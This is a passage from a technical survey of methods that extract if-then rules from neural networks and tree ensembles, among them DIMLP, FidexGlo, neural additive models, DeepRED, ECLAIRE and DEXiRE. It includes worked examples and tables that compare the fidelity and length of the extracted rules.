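3. Group the examples by the values of those inputs, and let the majority in each group decide whether the answer should change. Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, writes the result as a short formula.
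4. Join this to the current formula with "exclusive or" (XOR), which reverses the answer wherever the new formula is true. Then return to step 1.

The second stage replaces each logical operation with a few ReLU units. If s is the sum of r yes-or-no inputs, then

- "and" is max(0, s − r + 1) − max(0, s − r)
- "or" is max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)
- XOR of two inputs is max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1)

The sum can never exceed r, so the second unit in every "and" is always off. A check for stable neurons could delete half of the network's "and" layer without changing any output.

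The network gives the same answer as the formula for every combination of zeros and ones. This guarantee doesn't cover values in between, and further training can break it. It also doesn't mean that the formula is correct. Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested this on random functions that depend on only some of the inputs, and compared the compiled networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and width. These are five of their 11 settings:

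| Relevant inputs / all inputs | Training examples | K | Accuracy, compiled network | Accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 15 | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 8 / 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 8 / 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 8 / 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 8 / 20 | 1,048,576 (all) | 6 | 91.8% | 100% |

The compiled networks were more accurate in four of the 11 settings, mostly those with little data. They did best when K was large enough to include every relevant input at once. In the last row, the algorithm was given the correct answer for every possible combination of input values and still got 8.2% of them wrong, because each step could use only six of the eight relevant inputs.

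A compiled network may not have a short rule list either. To evaluate its formula, a reader must work out up to 20 smaller formulas and check whether an odd number of them are true. Even if all 20 were single conditions on different inputs, the whole formula would take 524,288 ordinary if-then rules.

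## Networks whose first layer reads one feature at a time

NN2Rules requires numeric features to be binned before training, but a network can also do the binning itself. If every unit in its first layer reads a single feature and can output only a few fixed values, the network's output can change only where one of those units jumps from one value to another, and each jump occurs at a threshold on one feature. Guido Bologna's Discretized Interpretable Multi-Layer Perceptron (DIMLP) works this way. Neural additive models keep the features separate until the output, where they add up one number per feature.

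### Where a DIMLP can place its thresholds

Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, describe the design. A first-layer unit multiplies its feature x by a weight w, adds a bias b, and passes z = wx + b through a staircase function. The staircase follows the S-shaped sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), but it rises in q separate jumps between z = −5 and z = 5. With the usual 50 steps, the jumps are 0.2 apart, at z = −4.8, −4.6 and so on up to 5. Solving for x gives the thresholds:

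x_k = (−5 + 10k/q − b) / w, for k = 1, 2, …, q.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) also lists k = 0, but the staircase has the same height on both sides of that point. The jumps are about 0.05 high near z = 0 and 0.0015 high near z = 5. The height of a jump affects how strongly later layers can react to the threshold, but not where the threshold lies.

Suppose x is a person's age, with w = 0.1 and b = −4. The formula then gives −10 + 2k, so the 50 thresholds are the even numbers from −8 to 90. If everyone in the input domain is between 18 and 80, only the 31 thresholds from 20 to 80 can separate two people, and the other 19 are redundant.

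A DIMLP's score is constant within each box formed by the thresholds, however many layers follow the first, so the network can always be rewritten exactly as a list of threshold rules. The list can be enormous, because ten features with 50 steps each give 51¹⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁷.

Many of the possible thresholds make no difference to the class. For example, suppose a unit switches from 0 to 1 at x = 3, and an output unit with a bias of −2 gives it a weight of 1. The output sum goes from −2 to −1 at the threshold, so the answer is "no" on both sides. With a weight of 3, the sum goes from −2 to 1, and the threshold separates the classes. Bologna and Hayashi call the possible thresholds virtual hyperplanes, and the extraction algorithm has to determine which ones change the class.

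A staircase activation function has zero slope almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. Bologna and Hayashi compute the gradients with the smooth sigmoid instead, and use the staircase only to measure the error, which determines when training stops.

### Choosing thresholds with the training data

The original algorithm uses the training examples and the class that the network gives each of them:

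1. Count, for each possible threshold, the examples for which it marks a change to a different class.
2. Build a decision tree, choosing at each node the threshold with the highest count for that region. Each path becomes a rule.
3. Delete conditions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lets its rule cover the most additional examples without changing any example's class.
4. Delete rules that are no longer needed.
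5. Move the remaining thresholds to other positions on the list if that lets a rule cover more examples, again without changing any class.

The third and fourth steps test for the same redundancy as the solver-based tests for decision trees, but only on the training examples. The resulting rules have 100% fidelity on the training set, which is all Bologna and Hayashi claim, but they can differ from the network elsewhere. For example, if a network answers "yes" only for x between 5 and 6, and no training example lies there, the extracted rules answer "no" everywhere.

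This algorithm is slow when there are many features, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of possible thresholds. Fidex, a newer method, builds rules up instead of cutting them down. It explains one input at a time:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and covers every training example.
2. Go through all possible thresholds, and add the condition that most increases the rule's fidelity to the model.
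3. Stop when the fidelity reaches 100%, or after a set number of steps.

FidexGlo runs Fidex once for every training example, sorts the resulting rules by how many examples they cover, and keeps rules in that order until every example is covered. The running time grows in proportion to the number of thresholds and to the square of the number of examples. A 64 by 64 grayscale image with 255 steps per pixel has 1,044,480 possible thresholds, so to reduce the work, the program skips a random 80% to 95% of the pixels and thresholds at each step.

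The published pseudocode for Fidex has no step that deletes conditions. If Fidex adds x > 3 and later x > 5, the first condition becomes redundant but stays in the rule unless some other part of the program removes it. Tracking each feature's interval, as for a single decision tree, would identify such redundant conditions.

### Rule counts on tables and images

Bologna, Boutay and colleagues tested FidexGlo on four small datasets with ensembles of 25 DIMLPs, and on three image datasets with convolutional networks. To use FidexGlo on an ordinary image network, they insert a fixed layer after the input that rescales each pixel and applies a staircase function, so the rest of the network receives only the function's output levels.

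| Data | Model accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 94.9% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 99.6% |
| Breast cancer | 97.0% | 14.2 | 2.2 | 99.4% |
| Divorce | 98.2% | 6.6 | 1.2 | 99.8% |
| Ionosphere | 92.8% | 21.2 | 2.3 | 97.8% |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9% | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.3% |
| Handwritten digits (small network) | 99.4% | 6,082 | 5.5 | 96.4% |
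| Happy or unhappy faces | 90.8% | 6,765 | 4.4 | 93.1% |

A person could read the rules for the first four datasets in a few minutes, but only individual rules for the last three. One rule for cracks covers 4,549 training images. It requires a dark pixel near the middle and bright pixels in the background, which is a plausible way to spot a crack.

Readable conditions can also show that a network relies on irrelevant parts of its input. Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, extracted rules from a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One rule for "benign" requires the pixel in the top left corner to be below 0.75 and its diagonal neighbor to be below 0.77, although the corner usually contains no lesion. Bologna and Fossati found that many benign training images are dark there and suggest that this comes from how the pictures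 were taken.

FidexGlo's rules can overlap, so an input may satisfy rules for different classes. The program then keeps only the rules whose class matches the model's prediction. Someone who has the rules but not the model cannot do this and may get contradictory answers. An input may also satisfy no rule. In that case, the published software, described in HES-XPLAIN's *FidexGlo*, calls Fidex to generate a new rule for that input, which also requires the model.

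To make image rules easier to understand, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, first train a small network to predict an image's class from a patch of 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 pixels. A second network receives these predictions along with the pixels, again through a staircase layer. A condition can then require, for example, that the patch at a certain position has a predicted probability of at least 67.65% of being part of a 0. One rule, which combines three such conditions with one that requires a dark pixel, covers 3,362 training images of zeros.

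The last column of the next table excludes test images that match no rule. Boutay and colleagues count these images as agreement, because the model's own prediction applies to them by default.

| Images | Accuracy | Accuracy, plain network | Rules | Training images per rule | Fidelity as reported | Fidelity where a rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1,825 | 473 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
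| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.7% | 92.9% | 22,233 | 6 | 76.6% | 69.0% |
| Happy or other faces | 92.5% | 92.9% | 7,277 | 23 | 91.5% | 89.9% |

All three rule lists have 100% fidelity to the network on the training data. On the CIFAR-10 test set, however, 24% of the images match no rule, and the rules disagree with the network on almost a third of the rest. The CIFAR-10 list has 22,233 rules for 50,000 training images, so it is closer to a record of the training set than to a description of the network. Extracting it took 52 hours on 48 processors.

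Each patch condition compares a single number with a threshold, but that number is the output of a small network that reads at least 49 pixel values. The patch rules are easier to illustrate than pixel rules but explain less, because the reader has to trust that the small network correctly detects part of a 0.

### The same method for tree ensembles

A decision tree's thresholds are already known, so a DIMLP can use them exactly. Bologna (2021), in *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks*, turns every path into a small network. A separate first-layer unit checks each condition and outputs 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. The next unit multiplies each of these outputs by 100 and adds a bias that makes the total 10 if all the conditions hold and −90 or less if any fails. A sigmoid turns these totals into almost exactly 1 and 0. For boosted trees, another layer multiplies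 the result by the leaf's value. The ensemble is then one large DIMLP whose possible thresholds are all the thresholds in its trees.

Across eight datasets, fidelity on test data was often well above 95% and never below 89.3%. Boosted stumps usually gave the simplest and most faithful rules. On mammogram data, they averaged 5.4 rules, which agreed with the ensemble on 99.9% of test cases. On Australian credit applications, a random forest and 100 boosted stumps were almost equally accurate (87.2% and 87.1%), but the forest needed 76.8 rules and the stumps needed 13.2.

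One set of rules predicts divorce from how strongly people agree with statements about their marriage, on a scale from 0 to 4:

- If statement 18 is at most 1, statement 26 is at most 1 and statement 40 is at most 2, divorce.
- If statement 18 is at least 2, no divorce.
- If statement 26 is at least 2, no divorce.
- If statement 40 is at least 3, no divorce.

The answers are whole numbers, so the first rule fails exactly when at least one of the others holds. The four rules therefore cover every possible set of answers without conflicts, and a reader needs only the first rule and "otherwise, no divorce". Surprisingly, strong agreement with the complaint in statement 40, "We are just starting a discussion before I know what is going on", predicts that the couple stays together, and the rules don't explain why.

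FidexGlo needs fewer rules than an exact conversion because it doesn't guarantee that the rules match the model on every input. Vidal and his co-authors found that the smallest single tree exactly equivalent to ten small trees trained on breast cancer data had 890 leaves on average. FidexGlo describes a forest of 100 trees for breast cancer with about 29 rules, which agree with the forest on roughly 99% of test cases.

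### One small network per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each feature its own network and add up the outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

All the networks train together. For a yes-or-no decision, the model answers "yes" when the sum is at least zero.

Each small network has one input, so if it uses ReLUs, it reduces exactly to a straight line plus one hinge for each threshold. The constants can all move into β. The whole model is then a table that lists, for each feature, a starting slope, the thresholds, and the change in slope at each.

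As an invented example, take a loan model with β = −0.5 and starting slopes of zero:

| Feature | Threshold | Change in slope, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20,000 | +0.5 |
| Income | 60,000 | −0.5 |
| Debt | 10,000 | −1 |
| Debt | 30,000 | +1 |

Income adds nothing up to 20,000, then 0.5 for every further 10,000 up to 60,000, and stays at +2 above that. Debt subtracts up to 2 in the same way. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 15,000 has a score of −0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes".

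The slope of the score with respect to income does not depend on debt. A threshold on one feature therefore cannot cancel a threshold on another, so we can merge and remove thresholds one feature at a time, as in a one-input network.

### The table compared with if-then rules

The loan model needs 3 × 3 = 9 if-then rules, one for each combination of an income range and a debt range, and each rule has its own linear formula. In general, a model with d features and K thresholds per feature needs dK table entries, d starting slopes and a constant, but (K + 1)^d if-then rules. If the slope changes at every threshold, no neighboring rules can be merged without changing the score. The next table uses K = 10.

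| Features | Table entries | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 121 |
| 5 | 50 | 161,051 |
| 10 | 100 | 25.9 billion |
| 20 | 200 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ |

Fewer rules may be enough if only the class matters. In the loan model, debt can lower the score by anything from 0 to 2. At an income of 20,000, the score is between −2.5 and −0.5, so the answer is "no" on both sides of that threshold and the boundary between "yes" and "no" does not bend there. At 60,000, the score is between −0.5 and 1.5, which includes zero, so the threshold matters. This check is easy because each contribution changes gradually, so the total takes every value between its minimum and maximum. With yes-or-no features, the total jumps between values, and the check becomes the subset-sum problem that arose for boosted stumps.

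Working through the nine cases gives a single rule. The model answers "yes" if

- income is at least 30,000, and
- debt is at most 25,000, and
- income minus twice the debt is at least 10,000.

The first two conditions are thresholds on one feature, but the third is a weighted test, so no finite list of threshold rules reproduces the class exactly. Additive models with steps instead of slopes, such as boosted stumps, avoid this problem because their score is constant within each box.

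Exact rules can be much longer than the table. The majority vote among 11 yes-or-no features, described in the section on boosted ensembles, is an additive table with 11 entries, but the smallest equivalent tree has at least 924 leaves. However, a reader of the table has to look up and add one contribution for every feature, while a reader of a rule only has to check a few conditions.

### Which features guarantee a prediction

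An additive table shows how much each feature contributed, but not which features were enough to determine the prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction. Such a set resembles an abductive explanation, except that the other features may move only a limited distance from their actual values. The guarantee therefore holds only near the input being explained.

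For an ordinary network, finding the smallest set can require checking every combination of features. Freeing one feature at a time, as for decision trees, is faster but can miss the smallest set. Suppose an input has a score of 3.2. Moving feature A within its allowed range can lower the score by up to 2.5, and moving B, C or D can lower it by up to 1 each. If the program frees A first, the score can fall to 0.7. Freeing any other feature could then push it below zero, so the explanation consists of B, C and D. If the program frees B, C and D first, the score can fall only to 0.2, and the explanation is A alone.

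In an additive model, the drops from different features simply add up, so freeing the features with the smallest drops first always gives the smallest explanation. Bassan and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument: if an explanation contains one feature and leaves out another with a larger drop, swapping the two still guarantees the prediction. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. For each feature's network, use a verifier (a program that proves statements about all inputs in a region) to narrow down the lowest output within the allowed range. Each query halves the remaining uncertainty. Stop once the order of the features by drop is clear. All the features can run in parallel.
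2. Search for the largest number of features, counted from the smallest drop up, that can be free at once. Each check of the whole model halves the remaining possibilities, so 30 features need about five checks instead of 30.

The threshold table offers another way to do the first stage. A function made of straight pieces reaches its minimum over an interval at an endpoint or a threshold, so evaluating those points gives the exact drop without a verifier. This is practical as long as the small networks have few thresholds.

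Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the one-at-a-time method, using two orders for freeing the features: the order in the dataset and an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature.

| Dataset | Features, new method | Features, dataset order | Features, sensitivity order | Seconds, new method | Seconds, dataset order | Seconds, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
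| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36 | 635 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133 | 474 | 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318 | 146 | 250 |

The new method gave explanations about a quarter as long on Breast Cancer and was almost 18 times faster. Its advantage varies more between datasets than the paper's abstract suggests. On Credit, the sensitivity order produced explanations of nearly the same size as the new method's, and on FICO HELOC the new method was the slowest of the three.

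People usually interpret neural additive models by plotting each feature's curve from sampled points. To test this, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The program then took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, with about three features each. But only 31% of the explanations on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC passed a check with the verifier. The lowest sampled value can never be below the true minimum, so the program underestimates the drops and frees too many features.

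### What the designs cost

The staircase seems to reduce a DIMLP's accuracy only slightly. The image networks with a staircase layer were within half a percentage point of the plain networks' accuracy, although they also received the patch guesses, which may have helped. Leaving out convolution reduces accuracy more. On the skin images, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, Bologna and Fossati's convolutional network was 81.9% accurate and an ensemble of DIMLPs was 75.6% accurate.

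Extracting rules from a network also does not always give better results than learning them directly. On thyroid data, Bologna and Fossati report that C4.5 learned seven rules with an accuracy of 99.4%, while a single DIMLP gave 16.5 rules with 99.3%. C4.5's rules are ordered, however, so each one has the unstated condition that all the rules before it failed, and the real difference in length is smaller than the difference in rule counts.

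Neural additive models cannot represent interactions between features. For example, the tree from the section on boosted ensembles adds 4 if x > 3 and y > 10, and 0 otherwise. Without the term that depends on both features, it gives 3 when both conditions hold, 1 when one does and −1 when neither does, so it is always off by 1. A cut-off of 2 still separates the first case from the other two, so the class is preserved. No additive model can preserve the class if it depends on whether exactly one of the two conditions is true (XOR).

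A DIMLP with only one hidden layer has the same limitation, since its output unit sums one staircase function per feature. Bologna and Hayashi use XOR to show why a second hidden layer is sometimes necessary. *Fidex and FidexGlo* compares DIMLPs with one and two hidden layers, which gives an idea of how much interactions between features matter. On the four small datasets, adding a second hidden layer of ten units changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Boosted trees allow a similar comparison between stumps, which are additive, and trees of depth three, which can represent interactions.

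| Data | Accuracy, stumps | Accuracy, depth three | Rules, stumps | Rules, depth three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 94.3% | 95.3% | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Breast cancer | 96.5% | 97.0% | 15.1 | 28.6 |
| Divorce | 97.6% | 97.6% | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Ionosphere | 93.0% | 93.8% | 13.8 | 28.4 |

Ignoring interactions lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on these datasets and halved the number of rules on two of them. The datasets have between 150 and 683 examples, which may be too few to learn complicated interactions.

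Agarwal and colleagues found neural additive models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models, which use boosted trees. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says they also report an advantage over sparse additive models. *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020) warns that the one-feature networks may overfit small datasets, and that making them very small to prevent this may leave them unable to fit the true shape of a feature's effect.

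## Deep networks converted layer by layer: DeepRED, ECLAIRE and later methods

An ordinary deep network mixes all its features in the first layer. With continuous features, its class boundaries are usually slanted. Threshold rules can follow a slanted boundary only in steps, so a short list of them is approximate. Layer-by-layer methods try to keep the error small by using the hidden layers as intermediate stages. They use decision trees to describe each layer with thresholds on the layer before it, then combine these descriptions into rules about the inputs.

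### DeepRED

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), extended CRED, an older method for networks with one hidden layer, to networks of any depth. DeepRED handles one class at a time and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Learn a decision tree that predicts, from the last hidden layer, whether the output for the class is above 0.5. Each path to "yes" is a rule about hidden units.
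3. For each condition in these rules, learn another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. Skip conditions that already have a tree.
4. Repeat step 3 until the trees test the input features.
5. Starting at the output, replace each condition with the rules for it, one layer at a time. After each layer, delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Step 5 preserves the trees' combined predictions. The errors come from steps 2 and 3, because the trees learn only from activations that occur in the training data and stop growing before they fit all of them. In the experiments, the trees had at most ten levels, and in most settings a branch could end once 92% or 95% of its examples had the same answer.

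### A substitution by hand

Take an invented network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has units a and b, and its second has units p and q. Suppose the first tree gives a single rule for "yes", which is "p > 0.5 and q ≤ 0.6", and the other trees give the following:

| Condition | Holds if |
|---|---|
| p > 0.5 | a > 0.3, or (a ≤ 0.3 and b > 0.7) |
| q ≤ 0.6 | b ≤ 0.4, or (b > 0.4 and a > 0.8) |
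| a > 0.3 | x > 0.2, or (x ≤ 0.2 and y > 0.6) |
| a > 0.8 | x > 0.6, or (x ≤ 0.6 and y > 0.9) |
| b ≤ 0.4 | y ≤ 0.5, or (y > 0.5 and x > 0.7) |
| b > 0.4 | y > 0.5 and x ≤ 0.7 |

Both p > 0.5 and q ≤ 0.6 must hold, so every way of meeting the first has to be combined with every way of meeting the second. This is where the number of rules multiplies. Two ways for each condition give 2 × 2 = 4 rules:

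- a > 0.3 and b ≤ 0.4
- a > 0.3 and b > 0.4 and a > 0.8
- a ≤ 0.3 and b > 0.7 and b ≤ 0.4
- a ≤ 0.3 and b > 0.7 and b > 0.4 and a > 0.8

The last two contradict themselves and can be removed. In the second, a > 0.3 is redundant. That leaves "a > 0.3 and b ≤ 0.4" and "a > 0.8 and b > 0.4".

Substituting the inputs turns the first of these into 2 × 2 = 4 rules and the second into 2 × 1 = 2. Two of the six are contradictory, and the rest simplify to:

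- x > 0.2 and y ≤ 0.5
- x > 0.7 and y > 0.5
- x > 0.6 and x ≤ 0.7 and y > 0.5
- x ≤ 0.6 and y > 0.9

DeepRED stops here because it only compares conditions within the same rule. Also testing for global redundancy would shorten the list to "x > 0.2 and y ≤ 0.5", "x > 0.6" and "y > 0.9", which cover the same inputs with four conditions instead of nine.

A rule with k conditions becomes rᵏ rules if each condition has r rules of its own, so three conditions with five rules each produce 125 rules. If each of the five rules has three conditions, the 125 merged rules have nine conditions each. One more layer then turns each merged rule into 5⁹, or about two million, rules, for a total of about 244 million. Deleting rules with contradictory conditions after each layer keeps the number lower, but the program has to generate the combinations first.

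### What DeepRED could extract

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks with many settings. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded the limits of 10 GB of memory or 24 hours, most of them by running out of memory while merging rules. On a network that separates handwritten 1s from other digits, only four of 21 runs finished. All four needed a preliminary step that removes input pixels as long as the network's accuracy stays within a set limit. This step can change the network's output.

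Extracting rules through the hidden layers helped on some problems but not others. One artificial problem involved comparisons between continuous features, such as x3 > x4, which a tree can only approximate in steps. On this problem, DeepRED's best rules were shorter and more faithful than those from a single tree fitted to the network's predictions. The single tree did much better on a similar problem without such comparisons.

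DeepRED succeeded most clearly on a hand-built network that decides whether an odd number of its eight yes-or-no inputs are "yes". A single decision tree never did better than guessing on new inputs. DeepRED needed only 150 of the 256 possible inputs to extract rules that matched the network on all the others. It has this advantage because the network combines its inputs in small groups. For a similar network with four inputs, four well-chosen examples out of the 16 possible would be enough, because they can include every combination of values within each pair of inputs.

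The extracted list has 128 rules with eight conditions each. None of the 1,024 conditions is redundant, because changing any one input reverses the answer. The rules are exact, but a person would learn far more from a one-sentence description of the problem.

### How ECLAIRE avoids the multiplication

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, compare DeepRED with a later version, REM-D, and with their own method, ECLAIRE. REM-D uses a newer tree-learning program, C5.0, and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it has them. Like DeepRED, it replaces one condition at a time, so its rules multiply in the same way.

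ECLAIRE replaces whole rules instead:

1. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the network's class directly from that layer's activations.
2. Take one of these rules and label every training example by whether it meets all the rule's conditions.
3. Learn a tree that predicts this label from the input features. Each path to "true" becomes a rule for the class that the original rule predicted.
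4. Do this for every rule in every hidden layer, and put all the results in one list.

In the invented network, ECLAIRE would label each example by whether "p > 0.5 and q ≤ 0.6" holds as a whole, and learn one tree to predict that label from x and y. The rule would need only one tree even if it had ten conditions. Rule counts add instead of multiplying, so if one hidden-layer rule turns into 10 input rules and another into 20, the list has 30 rules. ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers, the size of the largest layer and the cube of the number of training examples. The layers can also be processed in parallel.

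The layers produce overlapping rules, so an input may satisfy rules for different classes. ECLAIRE takes a majority vote among these rules, so deleting a globally redundant condition can change the result.

### Six datasets

The comparison covers six problems:

- **XOR:** 1,000 artificial points with ten features. The class depends on whether exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5.
- **MB-ER and MB-HIST:** two ways of classifying breast tumors from the activity of about 1,000 genes, with 1,980 and 1,695 patients.
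- **MAGIC and MiniBooNE:** particle physics data with 19,020 and 130,065 examples.
- **Letters:** 20,000 images of capital letters, described by 16 features.

Each cell gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the running time in seconds. The version of DeepRED in the table also uses C5.0. The last column is a black-box baseline, in which C5.0 learns from the inputs and the network's predictions without using the hidden layers.

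| Data | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1% / 9,150 / 391 | 88.2% / 3,337 / 116 | 91.4% / 87 / 4 | 53.0% / 1 / 0.2 |
| MB-ER | 92.3% / 4,141 / 329 | 92.3% / 1,573 / 155 | 94.7% / 48 / 61 | 93.0% / 22 / 21 |
| MB-HIST | 89.3% / 599 / 523 | 89.4% / 71 / 129 | 89.4% / 30 / 54 | 89.3% / 13 / 17 |
| MAGIC | 81.0% / 5,143 / 708 | 81.1% / 3,617 / 356 | 87.4% / 396 / 58 | 85.4% / 58 / 3 |
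| MiniBooNE | 86.4% / 263 / 3,983 | 87.3% / 1,183 / 2,981 | 94.6% / 1,485 / 2,931 | 94.1% / 151 / 87 |
| Letters | 4.1% / 16,203 / 2,849 | 4.0% / 13,144 / 1,577 | 55.7% / 1,219 / 473 | 60.3% / 468 / 5 |

ECLAIRE matches or beats the older methods, REM-D and DeepRED, on fidelity for every dataset. It is 28 times faster than REM-D on XOR and up to six times faster on the other datasets, though the two take almost the same time on MiniBooNE. The timings understate the difference, because REM-D and DeepRED needed much coarser trees to finish within six hours on the larger datasets.

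The rule counts of the older methods also vary widely. On XOR, DeepRED produces an average of 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of 16,010, compared with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to substitution, which multiplies together the differences in tree size that small changes in the training data can cause.

ECLAIRE's advantage over the baseline is much smaller. Except on XOR, it produces two to ten times as many rules as the baseline for at most two percentage points more fidelity, and on Letters its fidelity is lower. XOR is a special case because neither of the two relevant features is informative on its own, so a tree built one split at a time has no useful split to start with. Four rules with two conditions each describe the true XOR pattern, but even ECLAIRE produces 87.

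Fidelity on MB-HIST is hard to interpret because 91.3% of the patients have the same type of tumor. Always predicting that type would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which are right for 88.9% of patients. The fidelity figures for all four methods are probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the rules that did best on the test data.

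The choice of tree-learning program can affect fidelity more than the use of hidden layers does. On Letters, replacing C5.0 with CART, another standard program, raised the baseline's fidelity from 60.3% to 85.2%, with 1,094 rules. ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3%, with 3,706 rules. Treating the input features as one more layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 88.8% but increased the number of rules to about 4,800.

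Many of ECLAIRE's rules seem to add little to its fidelity. On MiniBooNE, extracting rules from half of the training data roughly halved the number of rules but lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

### DEXiRE's lossless and lossy steps

Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, aim for shorter lists. DEXiRE treats hidden units as switches and describes each layer with Boolean rules. It shortens these rules with a satisfiability (SAT) solver and by how often they apply. Only some of its steps keep the output the same:

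| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Copy the network, limit its hidden activations to between −1 and 1, and retrain the copy | Lossy, since the copy is a different network |
| For each class, keep only the units and states that occur most often | Lossy |
| Use a SAT solver to find contradictions in the Boolean rules | Lossless for the rules at this stage |
| Describe the first hidden layer with thresholds on the inputs | Lossy |
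| Substitute the rules for each layer into the next | Lossless for the rules at this stage |
| Delete rules that cover too few training examples of their class | Lossy |

The SAT check corresponds to DeepRED's cleanup. A rule's frequency does not show whether it is redundant, because a rare rule may be the only one that covers certain inputs.

Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on six small datasets. They counted conditions in the whole rule set instead of rules.

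| Data | Fidelity, ECLAIRE | Fidelity, DEXiRE | Conditions, ECLAIRE | Conditions, DEXiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 93% | 90% | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Banknotes | 95% | 95% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 86% | 90% | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Iris flowers | 89% | 95% | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Wine | 84% | 87% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Digits, 60% coverage required | 81% | 43% | 81.0 | 37.6 |
| Digits, 25% coverage required | 81% | 79% | 81.0 | 44.8 |

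(The text of the paper gives DEXiRE's fidelity on Iris as 90%, not 95%.)

The two rows for handwritten digits show how much the frequency filter can reduce fidelity. By default, a rule must cover at least 60% of the training examples of its class. If people write an 8 in three ways and a separate rule covers each, all three rules fail this test. Lowering the limit to 25% added only about seven conditions but raised fidelity from 43% to 79%.

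According to its abstract, DEXiRE produces rules with up to 74% fewer terms than ECLAIRE's. The largest reduction in the table is 54%, from 81 to 37.6 conditions on the digits, in the setting with 43% fidelity. The 74% figure seems to come from dividing the difference by the average of the two counts. With the 25% limit, DEXiRE's rules still have 45% fewer conditions than ECLAIRE's, and their fidelity is only two percentage points lower.

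### CORTEX and a 2026 example

Some recent work again treats the network as a black box. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) fits one tree to the network's predictions and penalizes errors on rare classes more heavily. If classes i and j have N_i and N_j examples, the penalty for mistaking an i for a j is (N_i + N_j)/N_i.

With 900 examples of a common class and 100 of a rare one, an error has weight 1.11 on a common example and 10 on a rare one. If a leaf has eight common examples and one rare one, labeling it "common" gives a weighted error of 10, while labeling it "rare" gives 8 × 1.11 = 8.9, so the leaf is labeled "rare". This weighting makes rare classes less likely to be missed, but the leaf's label now differs from the network's on eight of its nine examples.

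The next table compares CORTEX with the older black-box method C4.5-PANE and with an ordinary decision tree that also gives extra weight to rare classes. The networks have two hidden layers, and the figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Data | Fidelity, CORTEX | Fidelity, C4.5-PANE | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Rules, CORTEX | Rules, C4.5-PANE | Rules, ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
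| Abalone | 84.1% | 86.6% | 100% | 42 | 1,618 | 157 |
| Contraception | 83.6% | 87.1% | 100% | 18 | 492 | 86 |
| Credit | 87.5% | 86.2% | 100% | 12 | 205 | 38 |
| Mushrooms | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 1,575 | 16 |
| Page blocks | 97.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 18 | 694 | 34 |
| Waveforms | 88.8% | 79.4% | 100% | 53 | 1,434 | 175 |
| Wine | 85.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 22 | 805 | 144 |
| Yeast | 91.3% | 87.2% | 100% | 37 | 494 | 66 |

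CORTEX has by far the shortest lists in the table. RxREN produced at most nine rules on average, but its fidelity was between 11% and 63%. TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 41% to 99%. Its reported rule counts are not usable because they average between 1,505 and 1,530 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of about 885, which looks like a running total carried over from one run to the next.

Kopanja and colleagues fitted the rules to the network's predictions on the test data and then measured fidelity on the same data, which weakens the whole comparison. The ordinary tree reached 100% fidelity because it grew until it reproduced every prediction. The figures show how compactly each method summarizes predictions it has already seen, not how well its rules match the network on new inputs, so they can't be compared with the figures for ECLAIRE and DEXiRE, two methods the study does not include.

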